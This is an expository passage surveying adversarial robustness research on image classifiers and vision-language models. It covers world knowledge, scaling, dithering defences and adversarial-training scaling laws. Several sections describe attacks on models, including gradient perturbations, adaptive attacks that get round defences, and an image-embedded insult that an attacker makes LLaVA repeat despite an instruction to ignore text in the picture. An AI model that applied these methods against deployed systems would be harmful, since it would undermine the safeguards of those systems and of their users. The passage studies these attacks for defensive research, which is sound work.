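If missing knowledge caused the brittleness, models with more knowledge should be harder to fool. CLIP is one test, because it learned from captions and can sort pictures into classes that a user describes in words. Salvatore and colleagues cite 2021 work by Stanislav Fort, one of their study's three authors, showing that adversarial examples fool CLIP too.

However, CLIP is only weak evidence against the argument. A caption such as "my cat on the sofa" contains more information than the label "cat", but it does not include the facts that cats have four legs or that sofas stay still. A defender of the argument could reasonably say that CLIP learned which words go with which pictures and little else.

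Vision-language models are a better test of the effect of world knowledge. They combine an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers, with a language model trained on vast amounts of text. They can answer questions about how many legs a chicken usually has or how many stripes a logo has. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested whether such knowledge helps when the picture contradicts it. They used an image generator to add a leg to each of 91 animals, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals, and asked five leading models of the time to count the legs.

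The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the pictures of animals with an extra leg, their average accuracy was 2.12%. Across seven kinds of altered picture, including logos, flags and chessboards, it was 17.05%. About three quarters of all answers were those expected from memory or habit. Printing the subject's name in the picture lowered accuracy by a further two to six points.

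When an animal gains a leg, the correct answer changes but the model's answer stays the same, which is the reverse of what happens with an adversarial example. The result still shows that a model with the relevant knowledge can describe a picture incorrectly, and that the knowledge itself can cause the mistake.

Not all of the errors came from stored facts. Vo and colleagues also drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a pattern, except in one cell. The models had never seen these grids, but they counted the marks in that cell correctly only 22.44% of the time. More than half of their wrong answers followed the surrounding pattern. Across all the kinds of picture, removing the background raised average accuracy only to 38.14%. Some of the low scores must reflect poor counting, or a tendency to continue whatever pattern is present.

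### Do newer models still rely on memory?

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, using mostly small numbers so that difficulty in counting would matter less. They made 554 pairs of pictures, each with a normal version and one with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. They tested 16 models, including Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, mostly with step-by-step reasoning turned off.

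| | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People (majority of 25) | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | not given here | 64.6% |

Of the models' wrong answers on altered pictures, 77% were the normal number for that object. Models gave the normal number about two thirds of the time when a part was missing, such as an animal's leg, compared with 22% to 36% when parts had been added.

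Each figure for people is the accuracy of a majority vote among 25 viewers, which can be much higher than a typical viewer's accuracy. If every viewer independently had a 70% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. In Vo and colleagues' own test, people under time pressure scored between about 45% and 96%. People still seem to be much better at this than models, but the gap between one person and one model is probably smaller than the gap in the table.

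Larger models are not reliably better. In most of the model families Alzahrani and colleagues tested, accuracy on altered pictures rose with size, but in one it fell. *CDH-Bench* (2026), a set of 300 paired pictures that also covers attributes and relations between objects, found that larger models do not reliably avoid the problem.

Relying more heavily on world knowledge is not a general cure for brittleness, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a model's prior odds that a dog has four legs rather than five are 10,000 to 1, a log-odds of 9.2. An attack that shifts the evidence by 4.8, enough to reduce 99% confidence to 50%, could not overturn this prior on a picture of a normal dog. But the same prior would also make the model answer "four" when a clear view of a fifth leg favours "five" by 1,000 to 1, a shift of 6.9. *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence* (2026) describes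 the opposite risk, that weakening a model's priors across the board may correct its errors on unusual pictures but cause new ones on ordinary pictures.

People mostly avoid both kinds of error, so they must have strong expectations and also be able to tell when evidence should override them.

### Robustness without added knowledge

Adversarial training is a clear counterexample to a further implication of the argument, that a network without world knowledge will stay brittle. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network on the same small pictures and ten labels as an ordinary network, with no added information about wings, wheels or cameras, and it still became far more robust.

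Gaziv and colleagues used versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in the strength of their adversarial training. Stronger adversarial training alone made the networks less sensitive to small perturbations and brought the patterns they did respond to closer to those that affect people. The match is still imperfect, since people typically needed a perturbation about twice as strong to be affected to the same degree.

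A defender of the argument could object that adversarial training does supply some world knowledge, namely that a faint change never turns a frog into a truck. This is true in a sense, but the network learns it from more labelled pictures, the kind of training that, according to the argument, leaves out understanding. If any training that improves robustness counts as supplying world knowledge, no result could count against the argument, and it explains nothing.

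Levine and Feizi's classifier is an even simpler case. It takes a vote over random subsets of pixels, and its guarantee would hold equally well for pictures of objects nobody had ever seen.

Even with these methods, the most robust CIFAR-10 networks still make many errors under attack, and world knowledge might reduce them. Adversarial training also does little for the failures that look most like missing knowledge, such as those on the natural photographs of ImageNet-A. A network's resistance to faint changes seems largely separate from its knowledge of what objects are.

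### Building knowledge into a classifier

The most direct test is to add knowledge to a classifier and attack it again. Veerabadran and colleagues list several such changes that other researchers have found to improve robustness: separating objects from their background, estimating depth, representing each object in a scene separately, and learning several tasks at once instead of only naming objects. These results fit the idea that knowledge of object structure helps, but Veerabadran and colleagues mention them only briefly, without figures. Each change also alters what the network computes and how it learns, so any gain could come from those differences instead of the knowledge.

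The strength of the attack matters as well, as the history of failed defences shows. A defence that uses knowledge has to face an attacker who knows how it uses that knowledge. Three designs illustrate what such an attacker could try:

- A part-based classifier first looks for parts such as ears, wheels and wings, then names the object from the parts it has found. If a neural network finds the parts, the attacker can aim the perturbation at that network and make it report a wheel where there is an ear.
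- A system for road signs could contain the rule that a stop sign has eight sides. If one network reads "speed limit 45" and another reports an octagon, the system notices the conflict and refuses to answer. The attacker then needs one perturbation that misleads both networks.
- A generative classifier learns how probable each picture is for each class, and chooses the class that makes the picture most probable. The viewer in the thought experiment works in this way. But a real system has to learn those probabilities from data, and the attacker can search for small changes that make the picture more probable as a ship than as a cat.

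In each design, knowledge gives the attacker more to do. The rule about road signs should work well against an attack designed for only one of the two networks, but if the attacker knows about the rule, its value depends on how hard it is to fool both networks at once. Elsayed and colleagues designed each of their perturbations to fool ten networks, and these also fooled two others 57% to 89% of the time, although the changes were fairly large and the networks all had the same task. Adding a second brittle network may therefore provide less protection than it seems to. The rule can also fail even when it is correct, because it applies to the networks' outputs and not to the sign.

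Researchers can give vision-language models knowledge in writing. Alzahrani and colleagues added a warning to the prompt that some images were digitally altered, along with an instruction to count only what was visible. This is similar to telling someone about faulty pixels before showing them a picture. Average accuracy on the altered pictures rose from 49.5% to 53.8%. Letting four of the models reason before answering raised their accuracy by an average of 3.8 points. Vo and colleagues gave models examples of pumas with five legs, but this did not help, and some models' responses included doubts about whether the examples were valid. These experiments did not involve attacks, but they show that a model can receive a relevant fact in words and make little use of it when processing a picture.

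### Can perception use what a model knows?

Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply to the evidence from vision-language models that knowledge learned from text may not be available to perception. In Bengio's account, knowledge helps a person pick out the features that matter. But in many of these models, the encoder processes the picture first and the language model works with the result. Knowing that dogs have four legs may then affect the answer without helping the encoder decide which pixels belong to a leg.

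Some of the evidence fits this reply. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the number of legs directly from the encoders' output, and it was right 95.26% of the time, although the complete models almost always answered wrongly. The encoders had captured the number of legs, but the rest of the model did not use it. Alzahrani and colleagues found that models gave less weight to the relevant part of the picture when they answered wrongly. Increasing that weight raised accuracy by only 3.3 points on average, even with the best setting chosen for each model. Replacing a word such as "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so recognising the animal in the picture was enough to trigger the usual answer.

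But the same evidence also counts against part of the argument. If the encoder already registers the extra leg, these models fail because the system does a poor job of combining visual information with stored knowledge, not because their perception lacks knowledge. Adding more facts about animals would not correct that and might make it worse.

Defenders of the reply also need a way to check whether a model's knowledge is available to perception without relying on its resistance to attacks. Otherwise they could say that any model fooled by an attack had the wrong kind of knowledge. One check would be to compare two networks that are equally accurate on ordinary pictures and have not been trained on attacks, but only one of which has learned how objects look from all sides. If that network could recognise new objects in unfamiliar poses, it would have usable knowledge of their structure. If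 the argument is right, it would also be harder to fool with a faint perturbation or a single pixel.

Bengio and Mitchell both doubt that a model can acquire the right kind of knowledge from pictures and text alone. Bengio wants systems to learn about causes by experimenting and exploring. In a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), Mitchell calls it a fallacy to expect machine learning to extract common sense from data without substantial interaction with the world. But learning by acting does not guarantee robustness. Some programs learn to play Atari games by trying moves and observing the results, and Portside reports that Sandy Huang and colleagues made such programs lose by changing one or two pixels on the screen. An Atari game is a very simple world, though, and a robot that handles real objects might learn something more useful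 for vision.

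## Larger models and more data without training against attacks

Image models that trained on far more pictures have overcome many of the failures that ImageNet networks show on unusual settings, poses and textures. They have not become much harder to attack. Whether scale brings robustness depends on the kind of change a model faces, and also on what its developers scale up:

- They can scale ordinary training, with a larger network, more pictures or more computation, but no attacked images.
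- They can scale adversarial training, with the same increases for a network that trains on attacked images.
- They can spend more computation on each answer, for example by letting a model reason at length before it replies.

Training larger models on more data, without training against attacks, has helped greatly with distribution shift but hardly at all against an attacker who has the model's weights. Using more computation per answer has helped much more with text than with images.

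### Unaltered photographs

CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures, made the first large advance on the tests that ImageNet networks had failed. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared it with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. The two were equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but CLIP was far more accurate on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) went further with ViT-22B, a Google transformer trained on about four billion pictures. They paired it with a text encoder so that, like CLIP, it could sort pictures into classes described in words.

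| | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet | 76% | 33% | 3% |
| CLIP (2021) | 76% | 72% | 77% |
| ViT-22B with a text encoder (2023) | 86% | 88% | 90% |

People scored about 95% on ObjectNet in a preliminary test, so ViT-22B closed most of the gap with human accuracy. It also came close to people on images whose shape and texture suggested different objects. Among answers that matched one or the other, it chose the shape 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people and 22% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

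Scaling alone does not explain these gains. CLIP differs from the ResNet-101 in its design, the number and source of its training pictures, and its use of captions instead of labels. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) varied such factors separately and attributed most of the gain to the variety of the pictures and little to the captions or the size of the collection. This fits the account of shortcuts, because a rule that relies on one typical setting lowers the training loss less when the collection shows chairs in many rooms and from many angles.

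The ImageNet-A scores somewhat exaggerate the improvement. Hendrycks and colleagues chose those photographs because ResNet-50 failed on them, so a model with different weaknesses would score better even if it made as many errors overall. ObjectNet is better evidence because nobody chose its photographs based on a network's mistakes.

### Easy questions that models still get wrong

The newest models do more than name objects, and researchers now test them with questions about pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests 18 language models, nearly all released in the second half of 2026, on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and 79 families come with pictures. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

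The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A second measure, consistency, required a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Some of this fall is arithmetic, since a model must give 16 correct answers in a row. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would succeed only $0.97^{16}$, or 61%, of the time. The leading models did much better because their errors cluster on the same questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of them, was right on 97.8% of single tries, and allowing it four tries raised this only to 97.9%. It therefore got about 11 of the 544 questions wrong nearly every time and was almost perfectly consistent on the rest. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never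 got right, and half from answers that changed between tries.

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions include pictures. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). A language model classified the errors, and classification by a second model gave 72% instead of 73%. The models were most accurate on mathematical and step-by-step questions and least accurate on visual ones, while people showed the opposite pattern.

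The results do not show that people are more reliable overall. People averaged 90.8% on one question from each family, lower than the leading models' scores on a single try, and nobody tested people for consistency. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so the models probably make fewer errors on everyday questions.

The choice of questions can greatly change a model's score. For *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 questions about pictures that three people had all answered correctly, then removed those that models could already solve reliably. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the eight models they tested, solved 65.6% of the rest in at least one of three tries. No model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6 Astra was right on 96.8% of single tries. The reasoning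 settings may have differed, and many of the questions in that test had no picture, but most of the gap probably comes from how the researchers selected the questions. Neither test can therefore show how often a model errs on the pictures people normally give it.

### Ordinary edits

Larger models do not always give more stable outputs when someone compresses, blurs or brightens a picture. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six foundation models, general-purpose networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They applied nine kinds of edit at several strengths. For each picture and kind of edit, they measured the radius of the smallest ball that contains the outputs for all versions of the picture. A radius of 0 means the edits made no difference to the output, and 1 is the worst possible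 result.

Meta trained the DINOv2 models on 142 million pictures without labels or captions, and the larger model was steadier under every kind of edit. Larger CLIP models were generally less steady than smaller ones. Under JPEG compression, the average radius (smaller is steadier) was 0.084 for a large CLIP model and 0.038 for a DINOv2 model of the same size and design, though CLIP was steadier under some other edits.

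The study compared only three pairs of model sizes, and a model's output can change a lot without changing the predicted class. Liu and colleagues measured classification accuracy only for the most accurate model in each family. A blur that imitates frosted glass lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 68.4% to 59.0%, and the accuracy of a classifier built on the largest DINOv2 model from 86.6% to 82.9%.

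### A formula for robustness and size

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, looked for a general relationship between scale and robustness across 36 image models. The models had between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters, and their training collections ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. For each model, the researchers took the ImageNet pictures that it classified correctly and measured the percentage that it got wrong after a change. They called this percentage the attack success rate, $A$, and averaged it over six categories of change. They then fitted one line for the number of parameters, $N$, and another for the number of training pictures, $D$:

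$$A = 141.18 - 13.39 \log_{10} N \qquad\qquad A = 55.53 - 3.16 \log_{10} D$$

A model with ten times as many parameters has an attack success rate about 13 points lower, and one with ten times as many training pictures has a rate about 3 points lower. But larger models usually train on more pictures, so each line partly credits one factor with the effect of the other. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, they found

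$$A = 137.67 - 12.53 \log_{10} N - 0.46 \log_{10} D$$

Among models of equal size, then, ten times as many pictures lowers the rate by less than half a point.

The line for model size reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters, twelve times the size of the largest model in the study, and gives impossible negative rates beyond that. The true curve must flatten somewhere, but the study cannot show where. Extrapolating the line for data is even less sensible, since it reaches zero at about $4 \times 10^{17}$ pictures, roughly 17 million times the largest collection in the study.

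Even within the range of the study, a model's size predicts its rate only roughly. The formula predicts a rate of about 30% for SwinV2-L, a transformer with 198 million parameters, but the measured rate was 16.8%. For the largest DINOv2 model it predicts about 20%, and the measured rate was 10.3%, the lowest of any model. The gap between the predicted and measured rates can therefore be as large as the improvement from having ten times as many parameters. The largest DINOv2 model also did slightly better than models of roughly similar size that were trained on 155 times as many pictures. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute this to the careful selection of DINOv2's training pictures. That is plausible, but the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

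Despite its title, the study did not measure robustness to an attacker who searches for a network's weak points. The six categories were:

- random changes to hue, saturation, contrast or brightness;
- two kinds of translucent geometric mask laid over the picture;
- objects pasted into the picture;
- the corruptions of ImageNet-C;
- the drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet-R.

None of these tests used gradients, and the colour changes and masks did not depend on the network under test. The average rate is therefore closer to a measure of sensitivity to corruption and distribution shift than to the opposite of robust accuracy. Zimmerli and colleagues recommend repeating the study with gradient attacks.

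The researchers also compared models with six people on pictures with one of the masks applied. People classified more than 93% correctly even when the mask was at its heaviest, while the best models classified about 87% correctly. One of the two models closest to people was a small ResNet-50 that the researchers had retrained on masked pictures. Retraining helped with masks of new shapes but not with masks in new colours. Training on the right kind of change can therefore help as much as using a far larger network, but only for changes similar to those in training.

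### Attacks on foundation models

DINOv2 had the lowest attack success rates in that study, but it has almost no resistance to a white-box attack. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked three sizes of DINOv2, changing each colour value by at most 3/255. The task was image retrieval, which here meant using the network's output to find other photographs of the same Oxford landmark. Retrieval is usually scored by mean average precision, which is 100% if every matching photograph ranks above all the others.

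| DINOv2 version | Parameters | Unaltered pictures | Under three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 84.5% | 0.5–0.6% |
| Medium | 86 million | 88.2% | 0.5–0.9% |
| Large | 300 million | 88.9% | 0.5–1.6% |

All three versions scored below 1.6% under attack without a defence. Zimmerli and colleagues' formula predicts that a model 14 times as large would have an attack success rate about 15 points lower. Among these versions, the same increase in size changed the score by about one point at most, though the two studies use different scores. The small version was just as weak at classification, where projected gradient descent cut its accuracy from 94.9% to zero. These results do not cover models as large as ViT-22B, but they show no sign of a trend that would protect a model of that size.

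A weak encoder can also cause errors in the larger system that contains it. PaliGemma, a vision-language model with three billion parameters, uses a ready-made image encoder. Belousov and colleagues attacked only the encoder, without aiming for any particular wrong answer. Under the strongest attack, PaliGemma's accuracy fell from 95.9% to 71.0% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would get about half right. On questions with other non-numerical answers, it fell from 77.1% to 32.7%.

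### Does dithering protect a large model?

The defence in the study's title changes the picture before the network receives it. Floyd–Steinberg dithering, an old printing technique, rounds each colour value to one of a few levels and passes the rounding error to neighbouring pixels. With three levels, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.5, and the missing 0.1 makes the neighbours slightly more likely to round up. This preserves the overall brightness but removes most of the perturbation's faint pattern. Belousov and colleagues also tried blurring the picture afterwards to smooth out the speckles. With three levels and a blur, the small DINOv2 model classified 90.8% of pictures correctly without an attack and 79.6% under the strongest of the three attacks.

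That attack did not account for the defence, but the researchers also ran an adaptive one. Like Athalye and colleagues, they computed the gradient as if the rounding had left the picture unchanged. They tried ten versions of the attack and reported the most damaging, under which accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 77.3%.

This adaptive attack was probably too weak to show that the defence works. As Belousov and colleagues describe it, the attack accounted for the rounding but not the blur, although a blur is easy to differentiate. The blur also seems to provide much of the protection. With four levels, the attack lowered accuracy by 9.6 points without a blur but by only 2.1 points with one.

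The versions of the attack that rounded the picture at every step, instead of at about half of them, could hardly fool even an undefended model. Its accuracy was as high as 91.6% under these versions, compared with 0.4% under the original attack. Belousov and colleagues explain that constant rounding constrains the gradients too much. Because these versions search poorly even when there is no defence, their failure against a defended model is weak evidence of robustness. An attacker who differentiated through the blur and averaged the gradient over several slightly different roundings might do much better.

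Dithering also worked better on larger models. With three levels and no blur, retrieval scores under the strongest attack were 72.0% for the small version of DINOv2, 82.8% for the medium one and 88.9% for the large one. But these attacks were not designed to get around the dithering, so the scores mainly measure how well each model copes with speckles and with what remains of the perturbation after dithering disrupts it. Larger models seem to cope better with these, as they do with many other image changes that are not tailored to the model.

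### More computation for each answer

A model can also spend more computation after it receives the picture. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models, with no training against the attacks, became harder to fool on many text tasks when they reasoned for longer. In one task, an attacker inserted text into an arithmetic problem to make the model answer 42, and the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Extra reasoning did not reliably help where the rules were ambiguous, such as on whether a request counted as harmful.

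The researchers used o1-v, a version of o1 that accepts images, and listed the possible classes in the prompt. They tested it on ImageNet-A and on Attack-Bard, a set of photographs that other researchers had perturbed by up to 16/255 to fool Google's Bard. More reasoning generally improved accuracy on both sets, but McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that the attack success rate on Attack-Bard fell only from 46% to 39%.

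Even this modest improvement is hard to interpret. Zaremba and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success for the attacker, and more reasoning also improved accuracy on the original, unaltered photographs. Some of the seven points may therefore reflect better classification in general. The researchers also did not vary the attacker's effort on images as they did on text. The perturbations were not designed for o1-v, so an attacker with access to the model could probably have succeeded more often.

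*Humanity's First Exam* shows a similar difference between text and pictures when no one is attacking the model. With reasoning effort raised from low to high, Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and step-by-step questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual questions. A likely reason is that reasoning can correct a calculation error but cannot recover a detail the image encoder did not pass on.

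McDonald and colleagues tested whether extra computation helps against attacks on a picture only if the model is already fairly robust. They compared three versions of the vision-language model LLaVA: one with little or no adversarial training, one with a moderate amount and one with a large amount. Each picture contained an insulting sentence, and a white-box attacker changed the colour values by up to 16/255 to make the model repeat it. The researchers then added an instruction to ignore any text in the picture. They measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to produce the insult.

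After 300 steps of the attack, the instruction had raised the loss from 12.4 to 21.1 for the most robust version. It made almost no difference for the moderately robust version (7.0 and 7.2), and the least robust version repeated the insult despite the instruction. These figures are averages of only two runs. They also measure the effect of an instruction rather than of extra reasoning, though extra reasoning might help a model follow the instruction.

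McDonald and colleagues tested this more directly with InternVL 3.5, a vision-language model that reasons before it answers. Longer reasoning gave the model little protection until they retrained its image encoder on attacked pictures, after which longer reasoning helped much more. When the retrained model was shown an attacked photograph of a weevil, its reasoning mentioned the insect's characteristic snout 28 times. The original model's reasoning mentioned a snout four times and concluded that there was none, and its answer was wrong. Longer reasoning could not correct the encoder's corrupted description of the picture. On this evidence, extra computation per answer adds to the benefit of adversarial training but does not replace it.

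Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer reasoning consistently made language models less robust when the attacker had access to the intermediate steps. The results from OpenAI assume that these steps stay hidden.

Reasoning is one way to use more computation on an answer, and voting is another. Levine and Feizi's classifier votes over thousands of random subsets of pixels. It even gives a guarantee, but only because its designers knew what kind of change to expect. Extra reasoning doesn't require that knowledge, so it applies more widely but gives no guarantee.

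### The balance between attack and defence in language models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) measured how much computation attackers and defenders of language models each need. The researchers attacked text classifiers from two model families, with 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters, by adding a short string to the text. Without adversarial training, which means training on attacked texts, larger models were not reliably more robust. In one family, the attack success rate on film reviews fell from almost 100% for the smallest model to under 20% for the largest, but a spam filter more than 50 times as large as another was easier to fool. The researchers then trained the models adversarially. At every size they studied, when the defender doubled the computation for this training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate by less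 than doubling the computation for the attack. However, larger models took more computation to attack, so if the trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more computation than defending it. The result may not apply to pictures, where an attacker can adjust thousands of values by tiny amounts instead of choosing from a fixed list of words and word fragments.

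## Scaling up adversarial training

Researchers have measured how scale affects adversarial training more thoroughly for pictures than for text. On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 44% in 2018 to about 75% in 2025, as researchers trained larger networks on far more pictures. Some of the remaining errors are not really mistakes, and removing the rest will take much more compute.

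### What a training step costs

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the computation in one training step. Their unit is a forward pass, in which the network turns a batch of pictures into scores. An ordinary step costs about three units, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass that computes the gradients for the weights. An adversarial step costs about 27:

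- Ten steps of projected gradient descent cost 20 units. Each needs a forward and a backward pass, but this backward pass costs only one unit because it computes gradients for the picture and not for the weights.
- A forward pass on the unaltered picture costs one unit. It gives the attack the output that it tries to change.
- The loss compares the network's outputs for the unaltered and the attacked picture, which takes two more forward passes.
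- The last backward pass covers both pictures and costs four units.

Each step therefore takes about nine times as much computation as usual, even without a larger network or more pictures. For the networks that Bartoldson and colleagues used, training $N$ parameters on $D$ pictures takes about $7{,}822\,ND$ operations. The usual estimate for a language model is $6ND$, where $D$ counts words and word fragments. Much of the difference arises because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the picture, about 145 on average, working backwards from the formula.

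Their largest network, which sorted tiny pictures into ten classes, had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million pictures. Training took about $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the computation needed to train a language model with 6.7 billion parameters on a trillion words and word fragments.

### Robust accuracy since 2018

The public leaderboard RobustBench lists about 100 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255. The table shows some of the main advances.

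| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | A loss that also penalises changes in output (TRADES), tested at 7.9/255 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra photographs without labels | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs and a larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic pictures | 93.25% | 70.69% |
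| 2024 | 300 million synthetic pictures | 93.68% | 73.71% |

More data seems to have helped more than larger networks. The study behind the 2020 entry varied the two separately. Its large network had 57.14% robust accuracy without the extra photographs and 65.87% with them, a gain of almost nine points. A smaller network trained with extra photographs reached 62.76%, so the larger network added only about three points.

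The synthetic pictures come from diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce a picture. These models were trained on CIFAR-10's training pictures, so their output does not count as extra data on RobustBench. The synthetic pictures still help a great deal, because a network that trains for a long time on the same 50,000 pictures starts to memorise them.

Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, measured how synthetic training pictures affect a vision transformer's accuracy. After the same number of training steps, its robust accuracy was 56.9% when it trained only on the original pictures and 73.8% when nine tenths of its training pictures were synthetic. Clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 94.4%. They measured robust accuracy with projected gradient descent, a weaker test than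 AutoAttack.

### Current standings

The newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranked the 73.71% network first on CIFAR-10. At least two papers report better results that are not on the leaderboard.

| Pictures and limit | Best on RobustBench | Higher result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.71% | 74.97% (Wu and colleagues) |
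| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 42.66% | 44.07% (Wu and colleagues) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 71.0% (Wang and colleagues) |

CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of ten. Even the best methods score low on it, so they are still far from general robustness on small images.

The ImageNet leaderboard figure is probably a little too high, because it comes from AutoAttack alone and the network uses MeanSparse, an operation added after adversarial training. A MeanSparse network for CIFAR-10 scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it in first place, but an attack designed to target MeanSparse reduced this to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, a similar attack reduced a MeanSparse network's accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%. RobustBench therefore ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy that any accepted attack has produced.

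The 2025 results of Wu and colleagues also show that scale improves robustness when the design stays the same. Their smaller transformer reached 71.31% robust accuracy. A larger one reached 72.17%, and training the smaller one three times as long gave 72.52%. The larger one, trained five times as long, reached 74.97%, with 95.76% clean accuracy.

The higher ImageNet result comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. They trained a transformer with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned pictures from the web, about a thousand times as many as in ImageNet's training set, and then trained it on ImageNet itself. To reduce the computation needed, they split the training into a long first stage with small pictures and a weak attack, and a short second stage with full-sized pictures and an attack that took more steps.

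In a trial with a smaller transformer trained on ImageNet alone, halving the images' width and height cut the computation in the first stage by three quarters. Robust accuracy under projected gradient descent fell by only two points, from 54.5% to 52.5%. The billion-parameter network had higher robust accuracy than the leaderboard's best ImageNet network, and also higher clean accuracy (83.9% compared with 78.80%).

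Most robust networks are still much less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. Bunzel compared the ten most robust networks for each collection with the best ordinary classifier and found that they were 5.85 points less accurate on average for CIFAR-10, 13.06 for ImageNet and 21.21 for CIFAR-100. Part of this difference comes from comparing older designs with the best available ones. When Bunzel compared the 30 robust ImageNet networks with ordinary networks of the same or a very similar design, the average loss was 8.52 points.

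### A scaling law for robust networks

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far these gains could continue. They trained eight convolutional networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures, in more than 230 runs. The pictures came from seven versions of the generators. The researchers measured each version's quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is 0 when they match. The FID ranged from 35.54 for the worst version to 1.65 for the best.

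In its simplest form, which assumes perfect synthetic pictures, their law for the loss $L$ on attacked test pictures is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

The first term falls as the network grows, and the second falls as the number of training pictures grows. The third, $E$, stays the same however large both become. To allow for imperfect pictures, they replaced two of the constants:

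$$B' = B\,(1+\text{FID})^{\zeta} \qquad\qquad E' = E\,(1+\text{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

The fit gives $A = 6.69$ and $\alpha = 0.24$ for the network term, and $B = 9.89$ and $\beta = 0.23$ for the data term. The minimum loss $E$ is 0.48, and the two exponents for picture quality are $\zeta = -0.28$ and $\epsilon = 0.16$. Worse pictures raise the minimum loss, because $\epsilon$ is positive, and reduce how much additional pictures can lower the loss, because $\zeta$ is negative. The law predicted losses well for two generators left out of the fit.

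The largest network in the fits has 316 million parameters. When it is trained on 100 million pictures from the best generator, the three terms of its loss are about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56. The last term, which no increase in size can reduce, makes up more than three quarters of the loss.

To convert losses to accuracies, the researchers fitted a straight line to their results:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

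A loss of 0.73 corresponds to an accuracy of about 71%, and the minimum loss of 0.48 corresponds to the predicted plateau of about 90%. The accuracies below are converted from their other predictions using the same line. PFGM++ is one of their best generators, with an FID of 1.76.

| Training pictures | With $10^{25}$ operations | With unlimited computation |
|---|---|---|
| From PFGM++ | 80% | 84% |
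| Perfect synthetic pictures | 86% | 90% |

The 90% plateau thus requires a generator that nobody has built. With the generators of 2024, the law puts the limit nearer 84%.

Progress towards either limit is slow. This method makes the best use of extra computation when the network's size and the number of pictures grow at about the same rate. Even then, the fitted exponents imply that halving the reducible part of the loss takes about 370 times as much computation. Using $10^{25}$ operations, about 7,000 times as many as the 73.71% network used, would add 6 to 12 percentage points.

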